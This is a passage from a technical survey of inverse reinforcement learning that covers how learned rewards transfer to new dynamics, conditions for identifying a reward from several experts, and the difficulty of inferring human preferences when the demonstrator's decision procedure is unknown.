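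Restricting the reward to states wasn't enough to make it transfer. Fu and colleagues also tested GAN-GCL, an older adversarial method that judges whole trajectories instead of single steps. With a state-only reward, it scored −41.8 in the maze and −43.4 on the disabled ant, no better overall than with a state-action reward. It had also failed at ordinary imitation on every task except balancing a pendulum, so it probably never learned a useful reward to transfer.

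### A better imitator with a worse reward

AIRL soon gained a reputation for mediocre imitation, and researchers tried to improve it by changing the algorithm that trains the policy. Fu and colleagues had used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which learns only from data collected by the current policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns from older data as well, so it needs less interaction with the environment. It also adds an explicit bonus for randomness to the reward.

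Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested how this change affects the policy and the reward. For imitation, they compared SAC with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a relative of TRPO, on four simulated movement tasks. AIRL learned faster with SAC and reached higher returns, close to the expert's. They also updated the policy several times per discriminator update, because a discriminator that gets too far ahead of the policy overfits.

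For transfer, they froze the reward from each version and trained new policies on it in five changed environments:

- three mazes, one of them Fu and colleagues' moved-wall test and the other two leading to a more complicated layout;
- the ant with disabled legs;
- the ant with legs twice as long.

The rewards learned with SAC did badly in all five. When SAC trained the new policy on rewards learned with PPO, the returns were close to those obtained with the true reward. Zhang and colleagues recommend using PPO to learn the reward in the source environment and SAC to optimise it in the target.

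They also tested whether the good results depended on when training stopped. They froze the PPO reward at six points during the last million steps of training and got good transfer from all six. On the ant, though, the reward was still changing after 4 million steps and settled only after about 9 million.

Their explanation for SAC's failure is a theorem about the reward it recovers. Suppose the true reward r depends only on the state, and the expert is optimal in the ordinary sense, with no bonus for randomness. If SAC-based AIRL learns a reward r′ that reproduces the expert's policy, then

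r′(s) = r(s) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γα E[log π(a′|s′)],

where Φ is some function of the state, α is the weight SAC puts on randomness, and the expectations follow the expert's policy and the source transition probabilities. The last term cancels the bonus that SAC would otherwise pay for being unpredictable at the next step. It depends on the expert's policy and on where actions lead in the source environment, so it is wrong once the dynamics change. With PPO, which Zhang and colleagues treat as having no such bonus, the term is absent.

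The theorem doesn't cover every expert. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, log π(a′|s′) is log 1, and the last term is zero. The term also disappears if the expert values randomness exactly as SAC does, because then no bonus needs cancelling. The argument therefore applies to an expert who behaves randomly but whose values don't count the randomness as a benefit. Swapping PPO for SAC also changes how the learner reuses data, so the experiments can't isolate the entropy bonus as the cause. Zhang and colleagues tried TD3, which reuses old data without an entropy bonus, but the gradients that should have trained the policy vanished.

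Changing the optimiser improved the imitation and made the reward worse, and this experimental result doesn't depend on the theorem. Elsewhere in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that a bad reward can't produce a good policy, so getting a good policy is enough. They make that argument for MDPs in which behaviour identifies the reward, but their transfer results are good evidence that one can't assume it does.

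### Rewards that fail where they were learned

The action-based reward fails only after the environment changes, but some learned rewards fail even without a change. *EvIL* (2024) took the final reward from an IRL run and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy's return was negative on the simulated ant. On the simulated hopper, walker and humanoid, the new policies stopped improving well short of good performance. More training might not have helped, since these policies may have been stuck in local optima.

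These rewards did worse because of how adversarial methods train them. Ambiguity about the true reward can't explain the result, since even the log-policy reward gets a perfect EVD in the source environment.

Putting the best possible discriminator for a given learner into AIRL's formula and solving for f gives

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log [d_E(s)/d_π(s)],

where π_E is the expert's policy, and d_E(s) and d_π(s) are the frequencies with which the expert and the current learner visit state s. The first term stays the same throughout training. The second corrects the learner's current mistakes. Suppose the expert spends 10% of its time in a corridor. If the learner spends 20% there, the corridor gets a penalty of 0.69. A few updates later the learner may have overreacted and be spending only 5% there, and the same corridor gets a bonus of 0.69. Neither number reflects anything the expert wants.

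GAIL's reward has the same problem in a simpler form. When the two-action learner chose action a too often, the reward favoured b, which helped correct that learner. But a new policy trained from scratch on the reward frozen at that moment would always choose b, with an EVD of 1 in the source environment.

If training converges perfectly, the correction disappears in every state the expert visits. But in states that neither the expert nor the final learner visits, the last discriminator has no data, so f can take almost any value. A new policy soon reaches such states because it starts by acting nearly at random. The original learner went through them too, but earlier versions of the reward guided it there, and later updates may have overwritten those versions.

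Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe such rewards as local. The current policy can use them to improve a little, but optimising them fully needn't lead to the expert's behaviour. A global reward is one that a new learner can optimise from any starting point. The older methods aim directly for a global reward. Maximum causal entropy IRL, for example, solves the whole reinforcement learning problem for each new reward before comparing the result with the expert, so the final reward has been tested by full optimisation. Adversarial methods save computation by taking only a few steps of policy improvement between reward updates, so they can finish with a policy that matches the expert and a reward that no learner has optimised from scratch.

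Ordinary imitation scores don't reveal this failure, because they come from the policy trained alongside the changing reward. EVD in the source environment would detect it, provided the experimenter trains a new policy, but would still miss the action-based reward.

*EvIL* reduces the problem in two stages. The first, called IRL++, combines several reward models and resets the policy during training, which should expose the reward again to the behaviour of policies that have barely been trained. Policies retrained on the resulting rewards did much better, although training was slow on the walker and the ant. The second stage evolves a population of 64 candidates over 300 generations to find a shaping term that makes the reward easier to optimise without changing which policies are optimal. With this term added, new policies matched or exceeded the expert on the hopper and the humanoid.

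A policy retrained on a learned reward may score poorly because the reward favours the wrong behaviour, or because it favours the right behaviour but is hard to optimise. *EvIL* improved retraining scores with evolved shaping alone, which suggests that part of the loss came from the reward being hard to optimise.

### Making re-optimisation part of the training

Another remedy is to train the reward for its intended use. *BC-IRL* (2023) argues that earlier maximum entropy methods overfit because they learn rewards that are high around the demonstrations. A robot that has watched somebody clean one window could learn a reward for moving its arm through the positions in that demonstration, which won't help much with another window.

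BC-IRL trains a policy on the current reward, measures the policy's error against the demonstrations as behavioural cloning does, and then changes the reward so that a policy trained on it would match the demonstrations better. In the harder tests of generalisation, BC-IRL's rewards led to more than twice the success rate of the other IRL methods.

BC-IRL's objective still leaves the reward ambiguous, because the log-policy reward would also satisfy it. Many rewards satisfy the objective, so the improvement must come from which one the method happens to find.

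Other work tries to avoid the alternation between policy and discriminator. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) guarantee that no reward update lowers the likelihood of the demonstrations. They evaluate reward recovery separately from imitation, and claim to match or beat the best earlier methods on both, in simulated robotics and in a model of real animal behaviour. Raising the likelihood makes training more stable, but even a perfect likelihood is compatible with the action-based reward.

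*Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues, 2022) replaces the alternating updates with a single optimisation over the cost and the Q-function together. Each step keeps the new solution close to the last one, hence "proximal point". The method produces an explicit cost function and long-run values consistent with it, so a user can optimise that cost later.

The guarantees in that paper, like Abbeel and Ng's, concern the policy's shortfall. For costs that are weighted sums of features, with weights of length at most 1, Viano and colleagues show that the true weights solve the dual problem, the version of the optimisation that searches for a cost. If the expert is optimal, setting all the weights to zero also solves it. Under both solutions the expert does exactly as well as the best available policy, and this difference of zero is the optimal value of the problem.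 Avoiding adversarial training makes the optimisation better behaved, but whether the recovered cost is useful elsewhere depends on which solution the algorithm reaches.

### Keeping the reward in step with the policy

Diwan and colleagues try to get a global reward without solving a full reinforcement learning problem in every round. Their algorithm, TRIRL, starts from a zero reward and a uniformly random policy, which is soft-optimal for it. It then preserves this match between reward and policy throughout training. One round goes like this:

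1. Run the current policy and train a classifier to estimate L(s, a), the logarithm of how much more often the expert visits each state-action pair than the learner does.
2. Form a provisional reward r̃ = (1 − ε)r + εβL, where r is the current reward, ε is a step size and β sets how much matching the expert counts relative to randomness.
3. Improve the policy on r̃, but only within a trust region, a limit on how far it may move from the previous policy.
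4. Measure how strongly that limit held the policy back. The measure, η, is zero if the limit made no difference.
5. Go back to r and repeat the reward update with the smaller step ε/(1 + η).

The central theorem is that the policy from step 3, which is only the best one within the trust region, is the best of all policies for the corrected reward from step 5. In the two-action example, suppose the provisional reward favours a by 1, but the trust region lets the probability of choosing a rise only from 50% to 62.2%. That corresponds to η = 1, so the correction halves the reward update to match the policy's limited change, and the new reward favours a by 0.5. The soft-optimal policy for this reward chooses a 62.2% of the time, the same as the policy from step 3.

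The proof uses the log-policy reward. Keeping a policy close to its predecessor is equivalent to mixing the predecessor's log-probabilities into the reward. Because the predecessor was soft-optimal for the old reward, its log-probabilities can replace that reward without changing behaviour in the source environment.

The theorem assumes exact classifiers and exact optimisation within the trust region, and Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption holds with neural networks. To test performance in practice, they score three policies for each method: the one learned during IRL, a new one trained on the frozen reward in the same environment, and a new one trained on that reward in a changed environment. The scores are normalised averages over 20 random seeds.

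| Task | TRIRL, training | TRIRL, retraining | TRIRL, changed environment | AIRL, training | AIRL, retraining | AIRL, changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Half-cheetah, headwind | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Half-cheetah, Mars gravity | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.08 | −0.10 |
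| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.36 | not tested | 0.68 | 0.12 | not tested |

The changes to the maze and the ant come from Fu and colleagues. The headwind is 5 metres per second, and Mars gravity is a little over a third of Earth's.

The two criteria conflict most clearly on the hopper. AIRL imitated better than TRIRL, scoring 0.68 against 0.49, but a new policy trained on AIRL's reward scored only 0.12, against 0.36 for one trained on TRIRL's. The environment hadn't changed, so the low score can't be a failure of transfer. Retraining also lowered AIRL's scores in the other three tasks, most sharply on the ant and the half-cheetah, which is consistent with *EvIL*'s results.

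The rest of the comparison is weaker evidence that good imitators learn bad rewards, because AIRL imitated badly in these tests. It scored 0.45 in the maze, which is hard to reconcile with earlier work. Fu and colleagues' state-only reward nearly matched the true reward when the wall moved, and Zhang and colleagues got similar results with PPO. Here, AIRL scored 0.06 on the flipped maze, with a spread of 0.64. Diwan and colleagues report that only a fraction of the seeds reached any meaningful performance, and suggest this happened because the reward was local and the new policies started from different initial weights. They tuned each method separately for each task, so careless settings are not an obvious explanation. AIRL's success may depend a lot on implementation details.

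The experiments also included NEAR, a method whose training and retraining scores are the same by construction. Those scores were only between 0.09 and 0.46 across the four tasks, so a reward that stays fixed can still be poor.

TRIRL's reward transferred almost perfectly to the flipped maze and well to the disabled ant, which Diwan and colleagues describe as learning to turn and use its front legs. The ant's score in the changed environment is higher than its retraining score, so the two probably have different reference points and shouldn't be compared directly. Under Mars gravity, TRIRL's reward scored only 0.30. The reward in these tests was restricted to a weighted sum of learned features, which may explain some of the transfer, much as the state-only restriction did in AIRL.

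In principle, TRIRL solves the problem of rewards that nobody has optimised to completion. Diwan and colleagues accept that it doesn't resolve the ambiguity, since a global reward may be any of those that fit the expert in the source environment. They propose building assumptions about the reward into the learner to address this. Demonstrations from several environments could also help reduce the ambiguity, and Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose those environments to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward.

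## Conditions under which a learned reward carries over to new dynamics

A learned reward carries over to a target environment if the policy that is optimal for it there also does well under the true reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure this by the regret

J_T(π_r) − J_T(π_r̂).

The regret of a learned reward r̂ in a target environment T is J_T(π_r) − J_T(π_r̂), where J_T is the return in T under the true reward r, and π_r and π_r̂ are the policies that are optimal in T for r and r̂. The learned reward is ε-transferable to a set of environments if its regret is at most ε in each of them.

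This is the expected value difference in the target environment, except that the policies are soft-optimal and the return includes a bonus for randomness. In the two-action example, the action-based reward has a regret of 0 in the source environment and 0.46 after a and b swap destinations.

One way to get low regret under very different dynamics is to restrict the reward in advance, as AIRL does by letting it depend only on the state. The other is to collect demonstrations in more than one environment.

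### A second expert under different dynamics

In Cao and colleagues' formula, one expert's demonstrations do not determine the function v in the term v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′), where P gives the transition probabilities of her environment. A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics has a different P, so her demonstrations are consistent with a different set of rewards. The two experts' demonstrations together fail to distinguish two candidate rewards only if the difference between those rewards can be written as this term under each expert's P, though v may differ between the experts.

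The two-action example shows this when the agent spends one more step in X or Y and γ = 0.9. Let x be the reward for taking a and y the reward for being in X, with nothing for taking b or being in Y. The first expert chooses a 73.1% of the time, so a must be worth 1 more than b:

x + 0.9y = 1.

Raising y by 1 and lowering x by 0.9 would not change her behaviour. The second expert acts where a and b have swapped destinations, and she chooses a 26.9% of the time:

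x − 0.9y = −1.

In the second expert's environment, raising y by 1 requires raising x by 0.9. The only solution to both equations is x = 0 and y = 1.11, so the experts want to be in X and don't care about action a itself. If they had liked taking a, the second expert would have chosen it 73.1% of the time, and the equations would have given x = 1 and y = 0. The second expert's choices therefore provide evidence that x = 0, which AIRL's state-only reward assumes.

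### The rank condition

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a test for whether two environments differ in the right way. For each action a, write P¹ₐ and P²ₐ for the transition matrices in the two environments, put I − γ₁P¹ₐ and I − γ₂P²ₐ side by side, and stack the results for all the actions. With n states, the stacked matrix has 2n columns, one for each entry of the two experts' unknown value functions. If both experts are soft-optimal for the same reward, their policies determine it up to a constant if and only if

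rank = 2n − 1.

A rank of 2n is impossible, because adding a constant to every reward changes neither policy.

For MacGlashan and Littman's 30-by-30 grid, the matrix would have 3,600 rows and 1,800 columns and need a rank of 1,799. Anyone who knows the dynamics and the discount factors can calculate the rank before recording any demonstrations. Cao and colleagues had given an equivalent condition that was hard to check.

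The two experts can even share an environment if they have different discount factors. The condition is then the same as for recovering a state-only reward from a single expert, assuming such a reward exists.

No number of experts is enough to determine the reward fully if part of the state changes independently of everything else, as the weather, customer demand or share prices might. For example, a bonus for sunny days doesn't affect anyone's choices if nobody can affect the weather. In the two-action example, the agent's stage is such a variable, because the agent moves from the start to X or Y and then to the end whatever it does. The two experts' behavior therefore can't reveal a bonus given equally in X and Y, although this bonus would matter only in an environment where the agent could choose how long to stay there.

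Some target environments therefore don't require recovering the reward up to a constant. A learned reward carries over if every difference between rewards that neither source environment can rule out also leaves the optimal policy in the target unchanged. The same paper gives a condition of this kind for a third environment.

### Finite demonstrations and nearly identical environments

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows both policies exactly. Suppose that in the second environment a and b reach their usual destinations 99% of the time and swap them otherwise. The second expert then chooses a 72.7% of the time instead of 73.1%, and the equations are

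x + 0.9y = 1  and  x + 0.882y = 0.98.

The two equations still have exactly one solution. But subtracting one from the other gives 0.018y = 0.02, so a small error in the estimated choice probabilities has a large effect on y. With 10,000 demonstrations from each expert, the standard error of y is about 1.8, which is larger than y itself. With a complete swap, the standard error would be about 0.018.

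Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a case in which the learner gets the reward exactly backwards. The agent is in a good state, worth 1 per step, or a bad state, worth 0. In the first source environment, the next state is bad with probability 75%, whatever the agent does. In the second, that probability is 25%, except that one action in the bad state raises it by a small amount β. Since the actions hardly matter, both experts choose almost at random, and the negative of the true reward explains their behaviour almost perfectly. The rank condition holds for every β above zero. Yet in a target environment where the actions do matter, the reversed reward has a regret of 4.81. (The paper's printed definition of this target would give about 1.1. The figure of 4.81 fits a target in which the agent can leave the bad state whenever it likes and then stays in the good one for ever, where it is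 about 30% of the best possible return.)

Principal angles replace the yes-or-no rank test with a measure of how different the two environments are. The reward differences that an environment leaves undetermined form a subspace, the equivalent of a line or plane in more dimensions, and principal angles measure how far two such subspaces point in different directions. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, and each later one is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already used. The first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second angle, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds.

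Suppose both experts come within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. Its regret in any environment is then at most

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times larger.

With rewards of at most 1, a temperature of 1, γ = 0.9 and two actions, two factors alone in the bound for soft-optimal experts multiply ε̂ by about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, and point out that the bound describes the worst case. The bound can help someone choose between pairs of environments, but not decide how many demonstrations to collect.

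Their experiment supports the claim that the angle matters. Two simulated experts crossed a grid, one in north–south wind and the other in east–west wind, and the learner received between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. Stronger wind made the experts' environments more different, brought the learned reward closer to the true one, and reduced the regret in two new environments, one with the wind reversed to the south and one with no wind and relabelled actions.

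A practitioner who knows the dynamics can compute the angle with a standard matrix decomposition. The angle is also safer to use than the rank when the dynamics are estimated, because its error shrinks in proportion to the error in the transition matrices. Sampling noise can easily make an estimated pair of environments pass the rank test when the true pair would fail, so *Identifiability and generalizability* gives a separate condition for estimated matrices. The bound on regret also assumes that every policy visits every state with some minimum probability, which an experimenter can arrange by starting some episodes in each state.

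### Choosing where to collect demonstrations

If some environments reveal more about the reward than others, it makes sense to choose among them. Villin and colleagues study a learner that picks dynamics from a fixed list each round and asks the expert for a demonstration under them. This suits a robotics laboratory that can easily change an object's weight but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

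The method has two phases:

1. Go through the list in turn until there is enough data for a rough estimate of the reward.
2. From then on, pick the dynamics expected to add the most information, collect a demonstration there, update the estimate, and repeat.

"Information" here means how much the soft-optimal policy would change if the reward weights changed. If changing a weight would noticeably change the expert's behaviour under some dynamics, demonstrations under those dynamics are very useful for estimating that weight. The method prioritises the weights that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain.

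Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the worst regret over the list shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many dynamics are on the list. For dynamics outside the list, a second term covers aspects of the reward that none of the listed dynamics reveal, and more demonstrations cannot reduce this term.

The experiments used random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, lists of ten dynamics, and 100 demonstrations. The table shows the worst regret, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 dynamics that were not on the list. In an "evenly different" list, every pair of dynamics differs by a similar amount, while in a "mixed" list some dynamics resemble each other and others don't.

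| Method | Evenly different list | Mixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments on the list differed from one another by similar amounts, learning from several of them mattered much more than which ones were chosen. When the differences were uneven, the choice mattered too. The last two rows give reason for caution about IRL in general, because a reward learned in one environment and re-optimised in each new one did worse than the cloned policy, which ignored the change.

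Active choice reduced the number of demonstrations most in a set of 100 random mazes. Choosing mazes actively from the start reached the same regret with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The active method often chose mazes with no route to any goal. The expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that all the cells it can reach are worth the same.

The version with the guarantee, which includes the first phase, caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. The right length for that phase depends on the unknown reward and can't be computed, so Villin and colleagues gave it a third of the demonstrations. The theory also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is soft-optimal at a known temperature. If the expert is less than soft-optimal, the regret bounds grow by an amount proportional to the shortfall. The experiments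 used only simulated experts that fit these assumptions, so the fivefold saving may not hold with people.

### Learning the reward with the target in view

All these methods finish learning the reward before using it in the target environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues against this two-step approach when the learner already has some data from the target, which needn't come from an expert. An estimated reward always contains some error, and the second step optimizes the policy for that error as if it were part of the task.

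The alternative is to solve for the source reward and the target values together. Let q be the value function from which the method calculates the reward, and let M be the linear map that does so. A correct q satisfies a Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state and action to the values of what follows. If the fitted q is wrong by Δ, two things happen:

- the target receives a reward that is wrong by MΔ;
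- the source equation fails to balance, by −(I − γP)Δ, where P is a transition matrix for the source.

Multiplying the imbalance by M(I − γP)⁻¹ therefore gives −MΔ, and adding this to the target equation cancels the error. Solving the two environments' equations jointly makes this correction automatically, at least for small errors. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities remain, and the joint problem is larger and, with limited data, has its own sampling errors.

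The paper tests both approaches in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. The target differs from the source in its dynamics, discount factor and temperature. These results are for 2,500 source episodes, 25,000 target episodes and the lowest target temperature. Both error columns show mean squared error.

| Method | Error in target values | Error in reward | Regret |
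|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step | 83.38 | 5.63 | 0.171 |
| Coupled | 6.74 | 4.76 | 0.168 |
| Coupled, as a correction to the two-step solution | 6.42 | 18.62 | 0.168 |

The coupled method cut the error in the target values by a factor of twelve but reduced regret by less than 2%. At the other two temperatures tested, regret fell by about 4% and 1%. A policy depends on how the actions in a state compare, so an error that shifts all their values equally doesn't change the policy. The variant in the last row had nearly four times the reward error of the coupled method but the same regret. The coupled method would help someone who needs the values themselves, for example to estimate how a patient would fare, much more than someone who needs only the policy.

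The method resolves the ambiguity of the reward in advance, because coupling does not resolve it. As economists do, it fixes the reward of a reference action in every state. In the sepsis test, this action was giving no treatment. The guarantees also require the source data to cover the situations that the best target policy would reach. Users can check this only roughly, because they are still trying to find that policy.

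### Targets that resemble the source

With demonstrations from only one environment, and no restriction on the reward, transfer is still possible if the target is similar enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the regret in that case by

(2/η) × max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max},

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the source and the target and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards the learner would consider. More demonstrations reduce the first term, but only a more similar target or a narrower choice of rewards reduces the second. For learning from two experts a large angle is good, because it resolves the ambiguity. Between source and target a small one is good, because whatever was harmless in the source is then nearly harmless in the target.

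Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, measure similarity between the source and target by which state-action pairs the agent visits. They divide how often a good policy for the target visits each pair there by how often that pair appears in the source data. If this ratio is at most C for every pair, the number of source episodes sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to C. Their algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever data are scarce, so that a planner does not favor those state-action pairs.

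The algorithm estimates the set of rewards that make the expert optimal, and a user picks one. The theorem guarantees a policy that is nearly optimal for the exact version of that reward, which may differ from the expert's. Suppose an optimal expert always chooses a, the source data cover both actions equally, and the user picks the action-based reward. After the swap, a policy that always takes a visits each pair at most twice as often as the data do, so C is only 2 and the guarantee applies. This policy is optimal for the action-based reward but never reaches X.

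To transfer the expert's own task, Zhao and colleagues assume, following earlier work, that every reward that explains the expert in the source would also explain an expert in the target. They accept that this may hold only approximately in practice. The assumption fails completely in the swap, and testing it requires observing an expert in the target.

Sometimes the learner doesn't even know the dynamics under which the expert acted. A self-driving car might learn from recordings of a different car, for instance. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, consider a learner that tries to visit states as often as the expert did, but in its own environment. Compared with learning from an expert in that environment, the change in return is at most

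γR_max d / (1 − γ)².

R_max is the largest absolute reward, and d, which ranges from 0 to 2, is the largest total absolute difference between the two environments' next-state probabilities for any state and action. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is below the largest possible loss only if d is less than about 0.01, which means shifting no more than about half a percent of the probability between next states. Viano and colleagues prove that the bound is tight, so for some problems a small mismatch can cause a loss this large. They suggest using the bound to decide how accurate a simulator of the expert's environment has to be.

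Their remedy is to train the learner against an opponent that picks the worst dynamics within a set distance of the learner's own. They report steadier performance than with standard maximum causal entropy IRL when the expert's and learner's environments differ. The user has to choose that distance without knowing the expert's dynamics. The method also restricts the reward to states, for much the same reason as AIRL. It mainly produces a policy that tolerates some mismatch, so it is closer to robust imitation than to reward recovery.

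### Checking that the experts share a reward

The results that use several experts depend on the experts having the same reward and making mistakes in the same way. Suppose the second expert in the complete swap wants the same thing as the first but is more careful, with a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1. She chooses a 11.9% of the time, so a learner that assumes a temperature of 1 solves

x + 0.9y = 1  and  x − 0.9y = −2.

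It infers that x = −0.5 and y = 1.67. These values fit both sets of demonstrations perfectly, but they make the experts seem to dislike taking a, which neither of them cares about.

A third environment can reveal the mistake. If a and b each lead to X half the time, an expert who cares only about X chooses action a 50% of the time at any temperature. Under the mistaken reward, that figure would be 37.8%, and a few hundred demonstrations would be enough to tell the two apart. With more than two actions, even two environments usually provide some check of this kind. On the 30-by-30 grid, the two policies give 3,600 equations in at most 1,799 unknowns, so if the experts had different rewards or temperatures, usually no shared reward could satisfy all the equations.

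## Using a recovered reward as an account of what a person wants

A learner that assumed the wrong temperature for an expert inferred that she disliked an action she didn't care about. An experimenter can look up the temperature of a simulated expert, but not how a person turns her wishes into actions. People also make mistakes through impatience, habit and false beliefs, which a temperature doesn't describe. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) cites evidence that human data differ observably from data generated with the standard models of an expert.

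These errors matter most in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, expect increasingly capable systems to take on tasks such as planning cities, and to work too fast for constant supervision. A machine that optimises an inferred reward for such tasks will reach situations the demonstrator never showed. Held-out demonstrations don't include those situations, so a good score on them is no evidence about what the machine will do there. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, add that nobody can bound the loss in advance without knowing something about the new environment, because some environments amplify small differences between the learned reward and the true one.

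### Goals and ways of deciding

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a decision procedure, which they call a planner, that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. For any reward function, there is a planner that would produce the observed behaviour, so without assumptions about the planner, behaviour cannot rule out any reward.

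Here are four pairs that fit the two-action expert, both in the source environment and after a and b swap destinations.

| What she wants | How she decides | Chance of a | Chance of a after the swap | What a competent machine would bring her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | usually picks the better action | 73.1% | 26.9% | X |
| Y | usually picks the worse action | 73.1% | 26.9% | Y |
| Nothing | follows a fixed habit in each environment | 73.1% | 26.9% | X or Y |
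| To take her usual action in each environment | considers only the action itself | 73.1% | 26.9% | X, by always taking that action |

Demonstrations from a second environment ruled out the action-based reward only because the learner assumed that the expert was soft-optimal. Demonstrations don't separate these pairs, even if they come from a thousand environments.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that if a machine can't rule out any reward, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss. A machine that tosses a coin to choose between bringing X and bringing Y has a worst-case loss of exactly half the largest possible loss.

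In science, this kind of ambiguity is usually harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, discusses two theories that make the same predictions about everything. No data will ever favour one over the other, but someone who only wants predictions can use either. Similarly, the pairs in the table all predict the expert equally well. The choice between them matters when a machine takes the reward from one pair and optimises it with a better decision procedure than the expert's.

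### Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong one

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the object in question. The argument has three steps:

1. Applying a decision procedure to a reward produces the behaviour. A short addition therefore turns a program for any fitting pair into a program for the behaviour, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
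2. The "habit" and "usual action" pairs consist of the behaviour plus a short addition, which makes them about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
3. Reversing a pair takes two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the procedure. "Wants Y and picks badly" is therefore about as simple as "wants X and picks well".

The steps depend on a programming language in which these small operations are short to write, though one could design a language that expresses the sensible pair in a single symbol. Simplicity still fails as a criterion when it counts a program's running time as well as its length.

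Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complicated than the habit pair. A sensible account of a person has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when somebody argues with them. The conjecture is plausible, but the danger doesn't depend on it, because a tie between a person's goal and its exact opposite is bad enough.

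### Assumptions, other evidence and known biases

Every designer of an IRL system makes assumptions, so one reply is to make reasonable ones. Armstrong and Mindermann agree. They call these normative assumptions and argue that people must share some, since they often agree about what somebody else wants. Given demonstrations from both environments, assuming that the expert is soft-optimal at a known temperature eliminates every pair in the table except the one in which she wants X. But this result depends on the assumption, which the demonstrations can't confirm.

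Learning the decision procedure from data is harder. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

Another reply is to combine IRL with other data sources, as Skalse and Abate (2024) suggest in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. But learning from people's comparisons between pieces of behaviour, for example, still requires a model of how people answer, because someone who always chose the option she liked less would give the same answers as someone with the opposite taste.

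Evidence from inside the decision procedure is different in kind from evidence about behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards, and she calls after he has been betting confidently. She might want his money and have worked out the odds, or she might want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. Either motive would explain the call. If Alice were a program, one could read its code to see whether it calls when it expects to win or when it expects to lose, provided that its variables mean what their names suggest. With a human Alice, people would watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but they would be relying on shared assumptions about how people behave.

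A third reply is that human error has structure, and a learner that knows the structure can exploit it. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that irrationality sometimes makes the reward harder to infer and sometimes easier. For example, if a learner knows that someone looks only one step ahead, it can infer differences in immediate reward directly from her choices, whereas a far-sighted person's choices also depend on the value of what follows.

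In the same work, wrongly assuming that a person is soft-optimal harmed reward inference much more than any differences between the types of irrationality did, both on random MDPs and in a simulated car. In one grid, a person who sees at most four steps ahead walks to a reward at the bottom because the better one at the top is too far away for her to see. A learner that assumes she sees both infers that she values the bottom one nearly as much as the top one.

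### Which mistakes about the demonstrator are harmless

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the model of the demonstrator leave the learned reward usable. They suppose that the learner has unlimited data but is wrong about the function that turns the true reward into behaviour. Their stricter standard for a usable reward is that it ranks all policies as the true reward does, and their weaker one is that it has the same optimal policies as the true reward.

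| Model the learner assumes | Errors that preserve the whole ranking | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal, with perfect play afterwards | wrong temperature only | any, if the person's most likely actions are the best ones |
| Maximum causal entropy | wrong weight on randomness only | some, with no simple description |
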